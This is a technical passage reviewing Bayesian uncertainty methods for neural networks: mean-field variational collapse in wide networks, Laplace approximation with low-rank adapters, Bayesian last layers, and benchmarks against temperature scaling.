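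$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_q f(x)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{|x|}{\sqrt M}\sum_m |\bar a_m \bar b_m| \;\le\; \frac{|x|}{\sqrt M}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The last step holds because moving the means away from zero adds half the sum of their squares to the divergence.

To keep the same average output as the network widens, $q$ must therefore move further from the prior, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt M$. The improvement in fit does not justify moving that far. The prior has a divergence of zero, so the best $q$ never has a divergence larger than the improvement in fit it brings, and that improvement has a limit that does not depend on width.

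Suppose the data are $y = 1$ at $x = 1$ and $y = -1$ at $x = -1$, with a noise variance of 0.1. A perfect fit improves on the prior by at most 20 nats, so the approximate posterior's average output at $x = 1$ is at most 0.2 with 10,000 units and 0.02 with a million. If the units are linear, the exact posterior of a very wide network predicts about 0.95 at $x = 1$.

The exact posterior can do this because its weights can be correlated. With 10,000 linear units, a correlation of 0.01 between $a_m$ and $b_m$ in every pair gives an average output of 1 at $x = 1$, although every weight averages zero. The total divergence is about 0.5 nats, whereas a mean-field Gaussian needs at least 100 nats for the same output.

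Coker and colleagues prove the general result for fully connected networks of any depth. As width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian approximation converge to those of the prior, as if there were no data. The theorem requires an odd activation function with a bounded slope, a standard Gaussian prior, Gaussian noise of fixed size and a dataset that stays the same as the network widens. For some other likelihoods, they prove only that the mean and variance of the predictions converge.

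ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which a wide ReLU network does not revert to the prior. In their experiments, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit the data worse, though not always by moving closer to the prior.

They acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width. With one hidden layer, the guarantee needs a width much larger than the square of the number of training examples, and for CIFAR-10 that square is 2.5 billion. IVON's success with GPT-2 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, since that model was trained on 49 billion tokens. The theorem is better read as an explanation of why mean-field methods underfit than as a prediction that every large network will ignore its data.

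Sampling can avoid this fault because it does not require weights to be independent. Even where individual weights look much like the prior, as Kobialka and colleagues found in large networks, a sampler that reaches the right region can represent the combinations of weights that the data have fixed.

### The Laplace approximation and low-rank fine-tuning

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. It places a Gaussian at the trained weights and makes it narrow in the directions where small changes would alter the predictions most:

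$$\Sigma = (F + \rho I)^{-1}.$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures that sensitivity over the training data, $\rho$ is the prior's precision, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method usually assumes that the logits change linearly with the weights. Under this assumption, a logit with gradient $g$ has variance $g^\top\Sigma\,g$.

The Laplace approximation leaves training unchanged, but it describes only one peak of the posterior and assumes that peak is Gaussian. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that Gaussian approximations like this have a more basic flaw, which is that two parameterisations of the same functions can give different uncertainties.

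$F$ also has $P^2$ entries. A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its block of $F$ has 281 trillion entries. The standard remedy, Kronecker factoring, replaces the block with the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Together they have 34 million entries. This approximates the correlations within a layer and drops those between layers.

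Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces $P$ itself. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small correction $BA$, called an adapter, where $A$ has only a few rows and $B$ only a few columns. With a rank of eight, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applied the Laplace approximation to the adapters in Llama 2 7B, which have about six million weights in total.

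They chose fine-tuning because its datasets are small and it often makes models overconfident, whereas pretraining already gives fairly good calibration. A Kronecker factor for a 32,768-weight adapter matrix can have 16.8 million entries, so they kept only a low-rank version of it. Memory use during fine-tuning rose by just 1% to 5%.

The table gives their results on the small version of Winogrande, a set of two-option common-sense questions, and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. For the lower four rows, the researchers held back a fifth of the training data to choose the temperature or the prior's precision.

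| Method | Held-out data | ECE, Winogrande | ECE, OpenBookQA | Log-likelihood, Winogrande | Log-likelihood, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 0.312 | 0.161 | −3.15 | −0.99 |
| Dropout | No | 0.294 | 0.150 | −2.81 | −0.95 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | No | 0.247 | 0.133 | −2.46 | −0.87 |
| Laplace, last layer | No | 0.228 | 0.158 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| Laplace, all adapters | No | 0.021 | 0.064 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
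| Plain fine-tuning | Yes | 0.308 | 0.098 | −2.75 | −0.71 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.128 | 0.072 | −0.68 | −0.67 |
| Laplace, last layer | Yes | 0.116 | 0.054 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Laplace, all adapters | Yes | 0.078 | 0.035 | −0.66 | −0.62 |

Without held-out data, Laplace on all the adapters was far better than dropout or the ensemble. Temperature scaling closed most of the gap when held-out data was available. Last-layer Laplace also improved greatly on Winogrande with held-out data, which suggests that a badly chosen prior explained much of its earlier poor performance.

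The Winogrande log-likelihoods are less impressive than the ECE. The model got about 67% of the questions right. If it had stated 67% confidence in every answer, its log-likelihood would have been about −0.63, better than either temperature scaling or Laplace achieved with held-out data. Most of the log-likelihood gain came from removing extreme overconfidence rather than from identifying which answers were wrong.

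Laplace's advantage was smaller under distribution shift but still clear. Yang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA without held-out data and tested it on law questions from MMLU. The ECE was 0.352 with plain fine-tuning, 0.327 with the ensemble and 0.247 with Laplace. An ECE of 0.247 is still poor for a model that gets only 37% of the questions right.

Correlations between weights mattered here too, since a diagonal Laplace approximation, which ignores them, did not give consistent improvements. Dropout worked much better on RoBERTa-base, an older language model, than on the larger RoBERTa-large, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

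### Keeping the features fixed

A developer can keep a large pretrained network fixed and compute a posterior over only the last layer's weights, which preserves the network's rich features and keeps the posterior manageable. The variance of a logit is then $z^\top\Sigma\,z$, where $z$ is the input's feature vector and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights for that label. This variance is large when $z$ points in a direction that the training examples hardly covered.

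The memory and computation needed depend on the number of features and labels, not on the size of the network that computes the features. With 1,000 of each, the last layer has a million weights, and their full covariance matrix has a trillion entries. Some methods use one covariance matrix for all the labels, which reduces the number of entries to a million.

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) tests a Bayesian last layer on DINOv3 image models. The method uses a formula, instead of gradient steps, to update a Gaussian over the last layer's weights after each mini-batch. With the features fixed, it had better accuracy and log-likelihood than both temperature scaling and an earlier variational last layer on two of five tasks with the smallest network and on all five with the largest.

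With the largest network, it also reduced the false-positive rate for detecting unfamiliar images (at a 95% true-positive rate) by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2 compared with the better of the two alternatives. This result is more encouraging than that of Tran and colleagues, whose Gaussian process layer left detection almost unchanged. It suggests that a small Bayesian layer can work well with large pretrained features.

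However, the reported uncertainty is not quite a posterior given all the data. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the last layer's variance would shrink towards zero as batches accumulate. To prevent this, Marković and colleagues add a small variance $q$ before each batch. If each batch adds precision $\lambda$, the variance settles near $\sqrt{q/\lambda}$. With $q = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 100$, that is 0.0001, which an ordinary update would reach after about 100 batches. Adding variance makes sense when the whole network is training, because the features keep changing. With fixed features, the choice of $q$ partly determines how much uncertainty remains.

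In *BMDS-Net* (2026), a system that outlines brain tumours in medical images, a Bayesian last layer had an ECE of 0.0037, close to the 0.0035 of a three-model ensemble. The researchers note that the layer's uncertainty estimates treat the features as fixed.

That condition leaves something out. If $s$ is a logit and $f$ the function that computes the features, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid f)\bigr]}_{\text{last layer}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\bigl(\mathbb{E}[s\mid f]\bigr)}_{\text{features}}.$$

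Suppose two pretrained networks are equally plausible. For the same image, their average logits are 2 and −2, and the last layer adds a variance of 0.1 to each. The total variance is 4.1, but the variance computed with only one of the networks is 0.1.

Feature collapse is the extreme case. Li and colleagues' network placed dogs among the cats, and a last-layer posterior would be about as certain about those dogs as about real cats.

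Making a few earlier layers uncertain helps in principle. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) proves that several kinds of network with only some random weights or biases can approximate any sufficiently smooth distribution of outputs given inputs. The paper conjectures that most such networks can do this if they are large enough and have some randomness before the final layer. But the proof only covers what a network can represent, and it holds even if the random part isn't learned, so it doesn't guarantee that the spread of outputs reflects missing knowledge.

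Low-rank posteriors do reach earlier layers, since LoRA places adapters throughout the network, so each sample has slightly different features. But all the samples share the same pretrained weights, as ensemble members from one checkpoint do, and they probably inherit the same errors from those weights. Rosso and colleagues used this kind of posterior when they found that Phi-2's epistemic uncertainty stayed flat during fine-tuning.

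### Whether simpler calibration is enough

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. They say the need remains even with vast training sets, because developers often adapt large models to small datasets, such as personal records or costly scientific experiments. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also help people choose which data to collect next, or when to postpone a decision until they have more.

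They open with a chemistry question in which the user gives the formula for sulfuric acid but calls it osmium tetroxide. Bing Chat agreed with 100% confidence and Llama 2 70B with 90%. The example shows a real problem, but it is weak support for the methods that need less compute. The mistake probably comes from pretraining or from later tuning of the whole model, and a posterior over only a last layer or a new set of adapters leaves out uncertainty about the other weights.

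They also concede that nobody knows whether a scalable Bayesian method can reliably beat deep ensembles, and that it is hard to tell which functions a prior over weights makes more likely. They acknowledge that there are few Bayesian applications to large language models and that the field needs more convincing ones. If uncertainty estimates take much more computation than a single prediction, they accept that it may be wiser to use that computation for a better model. They propose applying Bayesian methods to only part of the network.

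The low-rank methods follow that proposal, and papers on some of them report large gains. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, tested models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. Their method adds about 420,000 parameters and 20% more computation to fine-tuning, and it reduced ECE by up to 84%. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) applies a Bayesian method to DeepSeekMoE-16B after training. This model routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The method had the lowest ECE of those compared on all six benchmarks.

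A large percentage reduction in ECE from an overconfident baseline is not strong evidence for Bayesian methods, though. In Yang and colleagues' tests on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, temperature scaling alone reduced ECE by 82%, from 0.261 to 0.046, while Laplace on all the adapters reduced it only to 0.075.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for simpler calibration. It benchmarks low-rank methods on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on related models that accept images. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods, BLoB and TFB, at every model size. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each weight in one of the two adapter matrices. TFB adds random noise to a trained adapter and raises the noise level until performance on a reference dataset starts to drop.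 The result is less surprising for TFB, which fits just one number, as temperature scaling does. Plain fine-tuning became more accurate and better calibrated as the models grew.

Samplawski and colleagues argue that the standard tests are partly responsible, because they leave little room for fine-tuning to improve the model. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They added harder tasks, including one on logic circuits where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

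The amount of training data also mattered. For an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores with small training sets, but the scores of all the methods converged as the training set grew, as one would expect if epistemic uncertainty about the adapters shrinks with more data.

Most of the Bayesian methods were also much slower than temperature scaling because they averaged ten forward passes per prediction, but they used no more memory. The exception was Laplace, whose memory use grew steeply with model size, in contrast to the small overhead that Yang and colleagues measured. The difference may arise because Yang and colleagues took their measurements during fine-tuning, while Samplawski and colleagues took theirs during prediction, when linearised Laplace needs gradients of the logits for every input.

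On medical images with heavy added noise, plain fine-tuning still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while confidence fell sharply with the Bayesian methods. Temperature scaling did about as well as the Bayesian methods.

The Bayesian methods had their clearest advantage in active learning, where a model's predictions are used to select its training examples. Training started with ten labelled examples of a task, matching a plotted curve to its equation, and each round added ten more. The Bayesian methods selected examples by disagreement, and the others by the entropy of their predictions. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace achieved better log-likelihood than plain fine-tuning and temperature scaling. ScalaBL was one of the best, with a posterior that covers only eight numbers per adapter, equal to the adapter's rank.

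Log-likelihood depends on calibration as well as on which examples the model learned from, so this test doesn't prove that selecting by disagreement yielded better examples. But choosing examples does require separating ambiguous questions from ones the model has not yet learned to answer, which temperature scaling cannot do. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling when the main goal is a calibrated classifier and held-out data is available, and Bayesian adaptation when the base model has learned little about the task and labelled examples are scarce.
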